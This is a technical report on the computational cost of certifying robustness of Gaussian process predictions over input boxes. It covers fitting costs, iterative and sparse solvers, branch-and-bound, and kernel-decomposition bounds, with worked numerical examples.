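# The computational cost of certifying Gaussian process predictions

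## What is certified, and what has to be computed

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that predicts a value and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. GPs are common where data are hard to obtain. For example, an engineer might run a slow simulation a few hundred times, fit a GP to the results, and then query the GP instead of the simulation. *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Posterior* (Tang, Kudva and colleagues, 2026) lists design, calibration and control among the uses of such stand-ins.

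One query to a Gaussian process gives the prediction at one input. If the input comes from a noisy sensor, an engineer may need to know that the prediction stays within limits for every reading the sensor could have produced. Certifying the prediction means proving this for all inputs in a region. The computing time required depends on the amount of data in the model, the number of input variables, the kernel and the precision needed.

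### A Gaussian process in one dimension

A Gaussian process (GP) can model an unknown function f that maps one number x to another. Before any data are observed, the GP assigns probabilities to the possible functions, and this distribution is called the prior. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a GP in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here, the random variables are the values of f at different inputs x.

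A mean function and a kernel determine the prior. Most authors set the mean function to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) determines how strongly the function values at x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It equals 0.995 for inputs 0.1 apart, whose function values are nearly equal, and 0.011 for inputs 3 apart, whose values are nearly unrelated. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth and need a distance of roughly one unit to change much. This distance is the length-scale, which the user can set.

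Now suppose two exact observations: f(−1) = 1 and f(1) = −1. Conditioning on them amounts to throwing away every function that misses either point. What remains is the posterior, which is again a GP, with its own mean and variance at every input. For N training inputs x₁, …, x_N with observed values y, the posterior mean is

$$\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad t=Sy,\qquad S=(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1},$$

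where K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of N kernel values, one for each training point, with weights t that may be positive or negative. In the example t = (1.157, −1.157), and the mean is a hill centred at −1 minus an equal hill centred at 1.

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a quadratic form:

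$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}S\,\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where **k**(x) lists the N kernel values between x and the training inputs. Written out, the subtracted term is a sum over all N² pairs of training points, against N terms for the mean. That difference returns later as a difference in cost. In the example the variance is 0 at both observations, 0.35 halfway between them, and close to its prior value of 1 by x = 4. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the observed values y do not appear in this formula. The variance depends only on where the data lie.

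Neither S nor t depends on x. Fitting the model means choosing the kernel's parameters and computing S and t. The computation required grows with the cube of N, but it does not have to be repeated for each new query or certificate.

### The two certificates

The region in a certificate is usually a box, meaning an interval for each of the d input coordinates. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses boxes that extend a distance γ to either side of a test point x\* in each coordinate. Using only boxes loses little generality, because finitely many of them can cover any closed and bounded region while extending past it by as little as one likes.

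For regression, where the output is a number, the certificate states that the posterior mean moves by at most δ within the box T:

$$|\mu(x^*)-\mu(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

In the two-point example with x\* = 0 and the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the mean is 0 at the centre and runs from 0.645 at the left edge to −0.645 at the right. A certificate is therefore true for δ = 0.65 but false for δ = 0.6. This definition does not depend on the variance.

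For classification, where the output is one of m classes, the certificate guarantees that the predicted class is the same at every point of the box. A GP classifier first computes a hidden ("latent") value with a posterior mean and variance of the form given above. It then passes this value through an S-shaped function to get a probability and averages that probability over the uncertainty in the latent value, so here the variance does matter. The latent posterior cannot be computed exactly, so practitioners approximate it by a Gaussian. The approximations change how S and t are computed, but not the formulas for the mean and variance.

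With two classes the picture is simpler than it looks. If the S-shaped function is the cumulative Gaussian Φ, scaled by a constant λ, the probability of the first class has the closed form

$$\pi(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\lambda^{-2}+v(x)}}\right).$$

The denominator is always positive, so π(x) exceeds 0.5 exactly when μ(x) exceeds 0. A larger variance moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it. The sign of the mean over the box is therefore enough to certify that the class stays the same at a threshold of 0.5. Certifying the confidence itself (for example, that the probability never drops below 0.9) also requires the variance.

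### Why tests and attacks are not proofs

Both certificates are claims about infinitely many inputs, so evaluating the model at a finite number of them can refute such a claim but cannot establish it. In the earlier example, with x\* = 0 and the box from −3 to 3, the mean falls to −1.03 near x = 1.2. Tests at −3, 0 and 3 miss this drop, returning 0.156, 0 and −0.156. Testing at the training points as well would still miss the minimum, since the mean is −1 there and the minimum lies a little further out. A finer grid gets closer, but a proof also needs a bound on how much the function can change between grid points.

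An attack is a test that searches for a bad input, usually by following the gradient. It also fails in the example. A downhill search for the minimum from x = −2 moves left, away from the hill at −1, and stops at the edge of the box, where the value is 0.156.

Patanè and colleagues observed the same failure on real models. They took one test point from each of four datasets, gradually enlarged a box around it, and compared a published gradient attack on GPs with their own guaranteed bounds. The bounds showed that the class could change in all four cases. The attack found no change for a synthetic two-dimensional dataset or for images of handwritten 3s and 8s, and for images of clothing it understated how far the class probability could fall. Near the synthetic test point, the gradient leads away from the boundary between the classes, so enlarging the box never helped the attack. On the fourth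 dataset, of spam e-mails, the model was close to linear around the chosen point, as a gradient attack assumes. Four points are too few to estimate how often the attack fails, but one miss is enough to show that an unsuccessful attack does not prove that the class stays the same throughout the box.

### From a certificate to a minimum and a maximum

Robustness can be checked from the smallest and largest outputs over the box. For regression, the mean moves by at most δ if and only if both extremes lie within δ of μ(x\*). For two-class classification, the class is constant when the minimum and maximum probability lie on the same side of 0.5. With more than two classes, Patanè and colleagues compare the minimum probability of the predicted class with the maximum of each other class. A model can fail this test and still be robust, because the two extremes may occur at different inputs. For m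 outputs, there are 2m extremes to find.

Finding these optima is a hard global optimisation problem. The posterior mean is a sum of hills, which come from positive weights, and hollows, which come from negative weights, so it can have many local minima. No general method finds the exact global minimum of an arbitrary non-linear function, but one can compute upper and lower bounds on it. The function's value at any point in the box is an upper bound on the minimum. A lower bound comes from a relaxation, a simpler function or problem that is guaranteed to lie below the true one over the whole box.

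In the example, the minimum of the mean on the box from 1 to 1.4 is −1.031. Subtracting the largest value of the right hill from the smallest value of the left hill gives a crude lower bound of −1.092. This is too low by 0.061 because the two values occur at opposite ends of the box. Cutting the box in half, bounding each half the same way and keeping the lower of the two results reduces the error to 0.038. The error is 0.021 with four pieces and 0.011 with eight.

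The tolerance ε is the gap between the lower and upper bounds at which the search stops. In the example, eight pieces are enough for ε = 0.02, but four are not. A bound has order of convergence p if its error on a box of width w is at most C·wᵖ for some constant C. The crude bound above has order one, and once the boxes are small, halving their width roughly halves its error. With a bound of order two, the error would fall to about a quarter. To make the tolerance a hundred times smaller, a first-order bound needs boxes a hundred times narrower, while a second-order bound needs boxes ten times narrower.

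Blaas, Patane and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* that this kind of search, known as branch-and-bound, reaches any chosen ε in finitely many steps for GP classifiers. Patanè and colleagues extended the result to regression and to more kernels. Their proof requires the error to vanish as the boxes shrink, but not at a known order, so it guarantees that the search ends without bounding the number of steps.

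Certification often does not require the search to converge fully. The lower bound is valid at every stage, so the search can stop as soon as that bound exceeds the threshold, even if the remaining gap is wide. Certification is difficult when the true extreme is very close to the threshold. If the minimum probability is 0.505 and ε is 0.01, for example, the search may end inconclusively with a lower bound of 0.497.

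### The model and the truth

These certificates apply to a fixed, trained model. Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that the data, the noise variance and the kernel parameters stay constant during the optimisation. A certificate therefore proves a property of the function μ(x) or π(x), but it is not evidence that this function resembles the one that produced the data. For example, a GP that predicts zero everywhere can be certified for regression on every box and for every δ, even though it is useless. A classifier can also be certified on a box where it assigns the same wrong class to every point.

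A trained GP can be certified and still differ from the true function. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise level 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and again at 3 and fitted the remaining parameters to the same data. The short length-scale produced a rapidly varying function with almost no noise (0.00005). The long one produced a slowly varying function, with most of the variation treated as noise (0.89). One could certify the models with length-scales 0.3, 1 and 3 to any tolerance, and the results would all be correct, but they would describe three different functions. The posterior variance also depends on the kernel the user chose, so it does not establish how close a model is to the true function. A claim about the true function needs assumptions about that function, which computation on the trained model cannot supply.

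### How to count the cost

This report uses big-O notation to describe the amount of computation. A computation takes O(N³) steps if, for large N, the number of steps is at most some constant times N³. Doubling N multiplies this bound by eight. The notation omits the constant, so it describes how the number of steps grows but does not predict running time in seconds.

Patanè and colleagues divide the running time of their method into the cost of bounding and the cost of refinement. With fitting added, the whole account reads:

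**total cost = fitting once + (number of boxes examined × cost of bounds per box)**

The first term is shared. An engineer who certifies a thousand test points pays for one fit and a thousand searches. The quantities that drive the cost enter in different places:

| Quantity | Fitting | Number of boxes | Bounds per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training points N | cubic growth | indirectly, through looser bounds | one kernel term per point for the mean, more for the variance |
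| Kernel | minor | how fast the output varies, how tight the bounds are | how hard the kernel terms are to bound |
| Input dimension d | minor | exponential in the worst case | moderate growth |
| Inducing points M | lower cost | indirectly | M takes the place of N |
| Tolerance ε | none | smaller ε, more boxes | none, except with more than two classes |

Inducing points are a small set of inputs that a sparse GP uses to summarise its training data. The exception for ε arises because Patanè and colleagues handle several classes by dividing the space of latent values into a grid of about 1/εᵐ cells, which adds computation inside every box.

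The number of boxes depends on d and not directly on N partly because of how the solver is designed. A general-purpose solver may introduce extra variables for the kernel evaluations and split on those as well. In *Global Optimization of Gaussian processes*, Schweidtmann and colleagues (2020) eliminate these extra variables from the search and report speedups of several orders of magnitude.

The two factors in the product are not fully independent, however. Tang and colleagues note that a bound built from many kernel terms of mixed sign tends to loosen as N grows, because large positive and negative contributions cancel in the true mean but not in the bound. Looser bounds require more splitting, so a larger training set can increase both the computation per box and the number of boxes.

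## Fitting and evaluating the exact model

Fitting a GP to N training points means solving N linear equations, (K + σ²I)t = y, for the N weights t. Most software factorises K + σ²I rather than computing its inverse S and then t = Sy. Factorising takes fewer operations and loses less accuracy to rounding. The usual method is the Cholesky decomposition, K + σ²I = LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal.

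### Where the cubic cost comes from

The algorithm computes L one column at a time. After finishing column j, it updates the remaining entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, it only has to update about (N − j)²/2 of them, with one multiplication and one subtraction each, so column j takes about (N − j)² operations. The total over all columns is about N³/3, which matches the figure in Oxford RSE's course notes, *Cholesky decomposition*.

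Once L is known, two triangular solves give the weights, each taking about N² operations. In the two-point example, the kernel value between −1 and 1 is e⁻² = 0.135, and the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.135, 0.991). Solving Lu = y from the top down gives u = (1, −1.146), and solving Lᵀt = u from the bottom up gives the same weights as before, (1.157, −1.157). Computing the whole inverse S from L takes a further 2N³/3 operations, which brings the total to N³.

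One factorisation is enough if the engineer already knows the kernel's parameters. Usually a program has to choose them, by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed values:

$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma^2I)-\tfrac N2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures the fit to the data, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. Both can be computed from L, since the determinant is the square of the product of L's diagonal entries. But a new length-scale changes every off-diagonal entry of K, so each step of the search needs a new factorisation. *Low-Rank Low Precision Training of Gaussian Processes* (Poguntke, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared exponential kernel with a separate length-scale for each coordinate, which gives d + 2 parameters including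 the overall scale and the noise. Once S is available, the gradient takes about N² operations per parameter, so the input dimension adds little computation as long as d is much smaller than N.

The number of steps is harder to predict. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that the search can end in a local optimum and that the result depends on the starting point. Restarting from several points multiplies the computation. They also note that the parameters are commonly chosen on a subset of the data to reduce computation. The full N³/3 operations are then needed only once, for the final weights.

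### The cost of one prediction

To predict the mean at a new input, the program computes N kernel values and takes their weighted sum. For the variance, it solves Lw = **k**(x) and subtracts the sum of the squared entries of w from k(x, x). This additional triangular solve takes on the order of N² operations for each test input, even with L already stored (Lin, 2025, *Scalable Gaussian Processes*). The table gives only leading terms and assumes double-precision storage (8 bytes per number).

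| N | One factorisation | Storage for the matrix | Kernel values for a mean | Operations for a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 8 MB | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 800 MB | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 100,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |

On a machine that sustains 10¹² operations per second, the three factorisations would take 0.3 milliseconds, 0.3 seconds and five and a half minutes. A parameter search of 100 steps at N = 100,000 would take about nine hours. That is slow but feasible, whereas 80 GB may not fit in memory. This is why *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2026) describes storage as the worse problem in many cases.

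Single precision halves the storage, but small rounding errors can cause large errors in the weights when two training inputs nearly coincide, because their rows in K are then nearly equal. For example, two inputs 0.1 apart under the squared exponential kernel give a matrix with a condition number (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest) of 400 before any noise is added. Poguntke and colleagues found that single precision can become the limiting factor in the full predictive solve when the condition number is large.

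### Why classification repeats the factorisation

In regression with fixed kernel parameters, the matrix K + σ²I is known before the solve begins. For GP classification, *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) uses the regression variance formula with S = (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix with one entry per training point. W⁻¹ replaces the noise term σ²I, but its entries depend on latent values that the algorithm is still computing.

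The Laplace approximation places the Gaussian at the peak of the true posterior. Lecture slides from GPSS, the Gaussian Process Summer School, suggest a second-order search such as Newton's method to find it. Each Newton step computes W from the curvature at the current latent values, factorises a matrix that contains W, and moves to new latent values, where W is different. Expectation propagation instead adjusts the entries of W one at a time until the mean and variance at each training point match those of a more accurate local calculation. Each adjustment takes about N² operations, so a sweep through all N points is also cubic, and the algorithm needs several sweeps.

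These loops run again for each parameter setting the search tries. With 100 settings and ten Newton steps for each, a classifier at N = 10,000 needs 1,000 factorisations, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, as many as a single factorisation at N = 100,000.

The Laplace approximation takes less computation than expectation propagation but can be less accurate. On a problem with two training points, Nickisch and Rasmussen measured the mismatch with the exact posterior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 0.557 for Laplace and 0.118 for both expectation propagation and the best possible Gaussian. They recommend expectation propagation in almost all cases unless computing time is very limited. The choice also affects certification, because the two methods give different means and variances and therefore different classifiers to certify.

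### Solving without a factorisation

Iterative solvers avoid computing L. They start from a guess for t, multiply it by K + σ²I, compare the result with y and correct the guess. A full multiplication takes about N² operations, and the program can recompute K in blocks instead of storing it. The number of rounds depends on the solver and, for most solvers, on the condition number. *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (2025) contrasts iterative methods, which keep the exact posterior and trade numerical accuracy for time, with sparse methods, which approximate the posterior. The paper deals with data that arrive in batches, where the solver uses the solution of the old system as a starting point for the larger new one.

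Lin's thesis combines such solvers with pathwise conditioning, a way of drawing whole functions from the posterior. It takes a random function f from the prior and corrects it with the data:

$$f_{\text{post}}(x)=f(x)+\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\big(y-f_X-\varepsilon\big),$$

where f_X lists the values of f at the training inputs and ε is simulated noise. Each sample needs one linear solve, after which the program can evaluate it at as many inputs as it likes for N kernel values apiece. The random prior function is itself expensive to draw exactly, so Lin approximates it with random features, which are sums of randomly chosen simple functions. Lin reports speed-ups of up to 72 times over established approaches when the solver runs to convergence during the parameter search.

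These solvers work with ordinary kernels, but Lin's largest experiments, with up to five million examples, rely on a kernel that is a product of two kernels on separate groups of inputs, such as location and time. The data must also lie on a grid of the two groups, with some values missing. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (2025) uses a larger dataset, with more than 3 × 10⁸ samples. Sketch-and-project methods repeatedly pick a random block of the equations and adjust the current solution to satisfy it. The paper proves that the basic method recovers the main components of the posterior mean at a rate that does not depend on the condition number. It uses a faster approximate version on the large dataset and leaves extending the proof to that version as future work.

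For a certificate, the solver's own error needs a bound too. Suppose the solver stops early with weights t̃ and leaves a residual r = y − (K + σ²I)t̃. The exact and computed means then differ by **k**(x)ᵀSr. Since the posterior variance is never negative, **k**(x)ᵀS**k**(x) is at most k(x, x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\mu(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|\le\sqrt{k(x,x)}\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\quad\text{for every }x.$$

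For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, noise σ = 0.1 and a residual of length 0.001, the exact and computed means differ by at most 0.01. The engineer can therefore widen bounds on the computed mean by 0.01 to get bounds on the exact mean. A looser stopping rule can make the error bound too large to be useful, even if the predictions are accurate on test data. For example, with a million outputs scaled to unit variance, y has length 1,000. If the solver stops when the residual is 1% of that length, the residual has length 10 and the error bound is 100. The alternative is to certify μ̃ itself and make no claim about the exact GP.

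### Ten million points with gp2Scale

Noack and colleagues keep the exact model and change the kernel. The squared exponential kernel is never exactly zero, so K has no zero entries, even for points so far apart that their values are practically unrelated. gp2Scale uses compactly supported kernels, which are exactly zero for many pairs of points. The basic one is a Wendland kernel. With r the distance between two inputs divided by a radius r₀, it equals

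$$(1-r)^8\,(32r^3+25r^2+8r+1)\quad\text{for }r<1,$$

and zero beyond that. Multiplying any other kernel by this one cuts off its long-range correlations. For data with genuine links between distant points, Noack and colleagues add terms that switch on correlation between chosen regions. If most entries of K are zero, special algorithms for sparse matrices can solve the system and compute the determinant quickly.

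Building the matrix still takes N² kernel evaluations, because the program must compute each entry to determine whether it is zero. gp2Scale spreads this work over many processors. The largest run used 10 million temperature measurements from the United States, with three input coordinates, on 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs. A dense matrix for this dataset would fill 800 TB. Each step of the parameter search took 477 seconds. The search was random (Markov chain Monte Carlo), and there was enough computing time for about 500 steps on a subset of one million points and 100 steps on the full data. Noack and colleagues extrapolated from these timings to estimate that a full run would take a week, and they describe the model they obtained as not yet optimal. Its root-mean-square error was 2.851, against 2.860 for the best competitor, a nearest-neighbour approximation. With only one run of each, this 0.3%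 difference is weak evidence that gp2Scale is better.

This kernel helps with certification in one respect, which is that the sum for the mean over a box only needs to include nearby training points. A point further than r₀ from every part of the box contributes exactly zero to the mean there. If the model includes long-range terms, some of the distant points have to be included again.

### Could exact fitting be much faster still?

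Kernel ridge regression, a method from outside Bayesian statistics, computes the same weights (K + λI)⁻¹y with λ in place of σ². Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) showed in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* that computing them takes almost N² time for some inputs if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this widely used conjecture, no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is substantially faster than trying all combinations of true and false for its variables.

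The argument is easiest to follow for support vector machines, another kernel method in the same paper. It starts from the problem of deciding whether any string in one set of N binary strings closely resembles a string in a second set of N. Under the conjecture, this search needs almost N² time once the strings are long enough. The strings then serve as training inputs, with a kernel so narrow that dissimilar strings have practically no correlation. If there is no close pair, the two sets have almost no effect on each other, so the optimal value for both together is nearly the sum of the values for each alone. A close pair moves the optimal value away from that sum. A fast kernel solver precise enough to detect the difference would therefore solve the search problem fast, which contradicts the conjecture.

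For regression, the theorem applies only when there is no noise, the squared exponential kernel is narrow, the dimension grows faster than log N, and the error is smaller than any fixed power of 1/N. It does not cover a GP with three input dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01. Backurs and colleagues say the result leaves room for faster algorithms on well-behaved data or at lower accuracy. The bound is also quadratic, so it does not show that the cubic cost of factorisation is unavoidable.

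### Why faster fitting does not make certification cheap

The mean is a weighted sum of N kernel terms no matter how the program finds the weights. Scampicchio and colleagues trace this to the representer theorem, which shows that the function minimising a penalised least-squares criterion always has this form. A general bound has to account for all N terms again in every new box.

If bounding one kernel term takes a single operation, the search for the extremes of the mean uses as many operations as one factorisation after N²/3 boxes, which is 33 million boxes at N = 10,000. Real kernel bounds take more than one operation, so the true number is lower, but for the mean alone, fitting can easily take more computation than the search. Bounding the variance takes N² operations per box, so the search matches the factorisation after only N/3 boxes, or about 3,300. Certifying a thousand test points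 with four boxes each takes 4,000 boxes, which is already more than that.

Methods for bounding the variance over a box use the entries of S, but an iterative solver returns t without computing S. One extra solve gives the variance at a single input, but not a bound over a box. Pathwise samples only estimate the variance, and with 100 samples the estimate at a point is typically off by about 14%. Recovering S takes one solve for each of its N columns. Each solve takes at least N² operations, so the total is at least N³, no fewer than the factorisation that the solver was meant to avoid. A compactly supported kernel does not solve the problem, because the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually dense.

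## Bounding the mean over a box: how the kernel sets the cost

The crude bound in the two-point example was too low because it used the worst value of each kernel term separately, and those values occur at opposite ends of the box. A better bound has to account for where in the box each term is large or small, while staying simple enough to minimise exactly.

Patanè and colleagues replace each kernel term with a simpler function of x that lies below or above it. For the most common kernels this function is a parabola in each coordinate, and parabolas with different centres add up to another parabola. The idea comes from *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2018), a paper on how likely a function drawn from the posterior is to change by more than a set amount near a test point. Blaas and colleagues extended the bounds to classification.

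### Splitting the kernel into an inner and an outer part

The method needs a bounded kernel decomposition, which consists of two functions φ and ψ and a procedure U. The functions reproduce the kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\psi\big(\varphi(x,x')\big),\qquad \varphi(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\varphi_j(x_j,x'_j).$$

The inner part φ must be a sum with one term per coordinate, each continuously differentiable. The outer part ψ turns one number into another. It must also be continuously differentiable, and it may switch between curving upwards and curving downwards only finitely often. The procedure U takes N coefficients c₁, …, c_N and returns a number that the weighted sum of inner parts never exceeds in the box:

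$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\varphi(x,x_i)\le U(c_1,\dots,c_N)\quad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

For the squared exponential kernel of the two-point example, φ(x, x′) = (x − x′)²/2 and ψ(s) = e⁻ˢ. With d inputs, φ is a weighted sum of d squared differences, but ψ is still the same function of one variable because the kernel depends on the inputs only through φ.

### Two lines around each kernel term

For a single training point xᵢ, φ(x, xᵢ) ranges over an interval as x moves through the box. The upper end is U with coefficient 1 for xᵢ and 0 for the other points, and the lower end is −U with coefficient −1 for xᵢ and 0 for the others. For squared differences, both ends can be computed directly from the points of the box nearest to and farthest from xᵢ.

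Over that interval, the method traps ψ between two straight lines. Where ψ is convex (curving upwards), it lies above each of its tangents and below the chord that joins its end values. The tangent is then the lower line, and the chord is the upper one. Where ψ is concave (curving downwards), they change places. Patanè and colleagues draw the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. This gives numbers a and b for each line such that

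$$a_L+b_L\,\varphi(x,x_i)\;\le\;k(x,x_i)\;\le\;a_U+b_U\,\varphi(x,x_i)\quad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

These are straight lines in φ, but for the squared exponential kernel they are parabolas in x, so they can follow a hill closely.

The concave case is rare. The second derivative of e⁻ˢ is positive everywhere, as are those of the outer parts of the rational quadratic kernel and the Matérn kernels with parameter 3/2 and 5/2, written as functions of the squared distance. The compactly supported Wendland kernel of gp2Scale is also convex in s = r², with second derivative 132(1 − r)⁶(6r + 1) up to the cut-off and zero beyond it. For all of these kernels, the lower line is always a tangent and the upper line a chord.

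A cosine switches between convex and concave, and on an interval containing a switch, neither the chord nor the tangent is guaranteed to stay on one side of the curve. Shifting the chord fixes this. If the absolute value of ψ's second derivative is at most B on an interval of length Δ, then ψ stays within BΔ²/8 of its chord, so lowering the chord by BΔ²/8 gives a valid lower bound and raising it by the same amount gives a valid upper bound.

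### Getting the signs right

A positive weight tᵢ preserves an inequality and a negative weight reverses it, so a lower bound on the mean uses the lower line for positive weights and the upper line for negative ones. With (aᵢ, bᵢ) as the line chosen for training point i, adding up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i\,\big(a_i+b_i\,\varphi(x,x_i)\big)\;\le\;\mu(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

The products tᵢaᵢ add up to a constant. The products tᵢbᵢφ(x, xᵢ) depend on x, and the bound needs the minimum of their sum, whereas U bounds a maximum. The minimum of a function is minus the maximum of its negative, so

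$$\mu_L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i a_i-U(-t_1b_1,\dots,-t_Nb_N)$$

is a guaranteed lower bound. For an upper bound, the program runs the same steps on −μ, whose weights are −tᵢ, and changes the sign of the result.

Anyone who implements the method from the paper should check this formula. The 2021 preprint's statement of the bound omits the factors tᵢ and adds U where it should subtract U of the negated coefficients. The 2022 journal version corrects the second error but not the first. The theorem still holds, because Patanè and colleagues multiply each line by its weight when they prove that the bounds converge. But in the example below, the journal's formula gives a "lower bound" of 0.97, while the true minimum is −1.03.

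### The two-point example on one box

On the box from 1 to 1.4, the true minimum of the mean is −1.031, and the crude bound was −1.092.

| | Training point −1 | Training point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.157 | −1.157 |
| Range of φ in the box | 2 to 2.88 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Line needed | lower, so the tangent at 2.44 | upper, so the chord |
| a and b | 0.300 and −0.087 | 1 and −0.961 |
| Weighted, ta and tb | 0.347 and −0.101 | −1.157 and 1.111 |

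The two constants add up to −0.810. What remains is a function of x,

$$-0.101\,\frac{(x+1)^2}{2}+1.111\,\frac{(x-1)^2}{2},$$

which is a single parabola with its lowest point at x = 1.199, inside the box. Its value there is −0.222, so the lower bound is −1.0315. The error is 0.0007, about ninety times smaller than that of the crude bound.

The crude bound is sometimes tighter than the parabola. On the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the mean falls steadily from left to right, and both kernel terms reach their worst values at the same end. The crude bound is therefore exact, at −0.645. The tangent and the chord give −0.711, because φ varies by a full unit for both points and the lines fit ψ less well. A search using this bound alone would have to split the box to certify δ = 0.65, which the crude bound certifies without splitting. A program can compute both bounds and keep the better one with little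 extra work, since both start from the same ranges of φ.

### What U costs for the squared exponential kernel

With d inputs, the inner part of this kernel is φ(x, x′) = Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², where θⱼ is large for coordinates with a short length-scale. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\varphi(x,x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\big(Cx_j^2-2B_jx_j+A_j\big),$$

$$C=\sum_i c_i,\qquad B_j=\sum_i c_i x_{ij},\qquad A_j=\sum_i c_i x_{ij}^2,$$

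where xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of training point i. Each coordinate now has its own parabola, and the box lets each coordinate vary independently of the others. To find the exact maximum, the program evaluates every parabola at the two ends of its interval and, where it opens downwards, at its peak if the peak lies inside. One search in d dimensions has become d searches in one dimension. The decomposition requires φ to be a sum over coordinates for this reason.

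Computing this U takes O(Nd) time, not the O(N + d) that Patanè and colleagues give. Their figure would be right if the Bⱼ were already known, but each of the d numbers Bⱼ is a sum over all N training points. The program cannot compute them once and store them, because the coefficients cᵢ contain the slopes of the lines, which change from box to box. The Aⱼ do not need to be computed separately, because only their weighted total matters and the program can store one number per training point for it.

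The correction changes little in practice. Finding the range of φ for every training point already takes O(Nd) operations per box, as does an ordinary prediction, which computes N distances in d dimensions. By a rough count, the bound takes a dozen operations per training point and coordinate, plus about fifty per training point for the exponentials and the two lines, which is a few times the work of one prediction. At N = 10,000 and d = 10, this comes to 1.7 million operations per box, so a search uses as many operations as one Cholesky factorisation after about 200,000 boxes. Counting only one operation per training point would put that figure at 33 million boxes.

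### How fast the error shrinks

Patanè and colleagues prove that the bound on the mean converges to the true value as the box shrinks, provided that U does. The following derivation uses the curvature of ψ to obtain a rate of convergence.

Let Δᵢ be the length of the interval that φ(x, xᵢ) covers in the box, and let Bᵢ now stand for the largest size of ψ″ on that interval. The chord and the midpoint tangent each stay within BᵢΔᵢ²/8 of ψ. The weighted sum of lines therefore lies below the mean by at most

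$$E=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{N}|t_i|\,B_i\,\Delta_i^2.$$

Because φ is smooth, Δᵢ shrinks in proportion to the box width w, so E shrinks as w². For the squared exponential kernel, U is exact and minimising the sum of lines adds no further error, so the bound has order of convergence two. Δᵢ adds up the contributions of all d coordinates. If these are of similar size, the constant in front of w² grows as d².

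The result depends on U maximizing the whole sum at a single x. If U bounds each of the N terms separately and adds the bounds, it in effect allows a different x for every training point. The additional error can be as large as Σ|tᵢbᵢ|Δᵢ, which shrinks only linearly with w.

The two-point example shows the difference. The boxes below are all centred at 1.2, close to the true minimum. All three columns give the error of the lower bound.

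| Box width | Crude bound | Lines, each term minimised separately | Lines, sum minimised jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.00069 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.00021 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.00006 |

Linear bounds without the joint minimisation are no better than the crude bound here. With the joint minimisation, the last halving of the box's width cuts the error to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

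### The same steps for other kernels

Patanè and colleagues derive decompositions for the squared exponential, rational quadratic, Matérn, periodic and spectral kernels, and for sums and products of kernels. In the table, s is the value of φ, and the constant factor in front of each kernel is omitted. The costs include all the work for one box, including computing the ranges of φ. The costs and orders of convergence follow from the arguments in this section and are not quoted from the paper.

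| Kernel | Inner part φ | Outer part ψ(s) | How to compute U | Cost per box | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² | e⁻ˢ | one parabola per coordinate, exact | O(Nd) | 2 |
| Rational quadratic | same | (1 + s/α)^(−α) | same | O(Nd) | 2 |
| Matérn-3/2 | same | (1 + √(3s)) e^(−√(3s)) | same | O(Nd) | 2 |
| Matérn-5/2 | same | (1 + √(5s) + 5s/3) e^(−√(5s)) | same | O(Nd) | 2 |
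| Periodic | Σⱼ θⱼ sin²(pⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)) | e⁻ˢ | each term separately | O(Nd) | 1 |
| Periodic, terms combined | same | e⁻ˢ | one sine wave per coordinate, exact | O(Nd) | 2 |
| Sum of two kernels | one for each | one for each | add the inner sums first if possible | both costs added | 2 if joint, otherwise 1 |
| Product of two kernels | one for each | one for each | linear bound on the product, then as for a sum | both costs added | 2 if joint, otherwise 1 |
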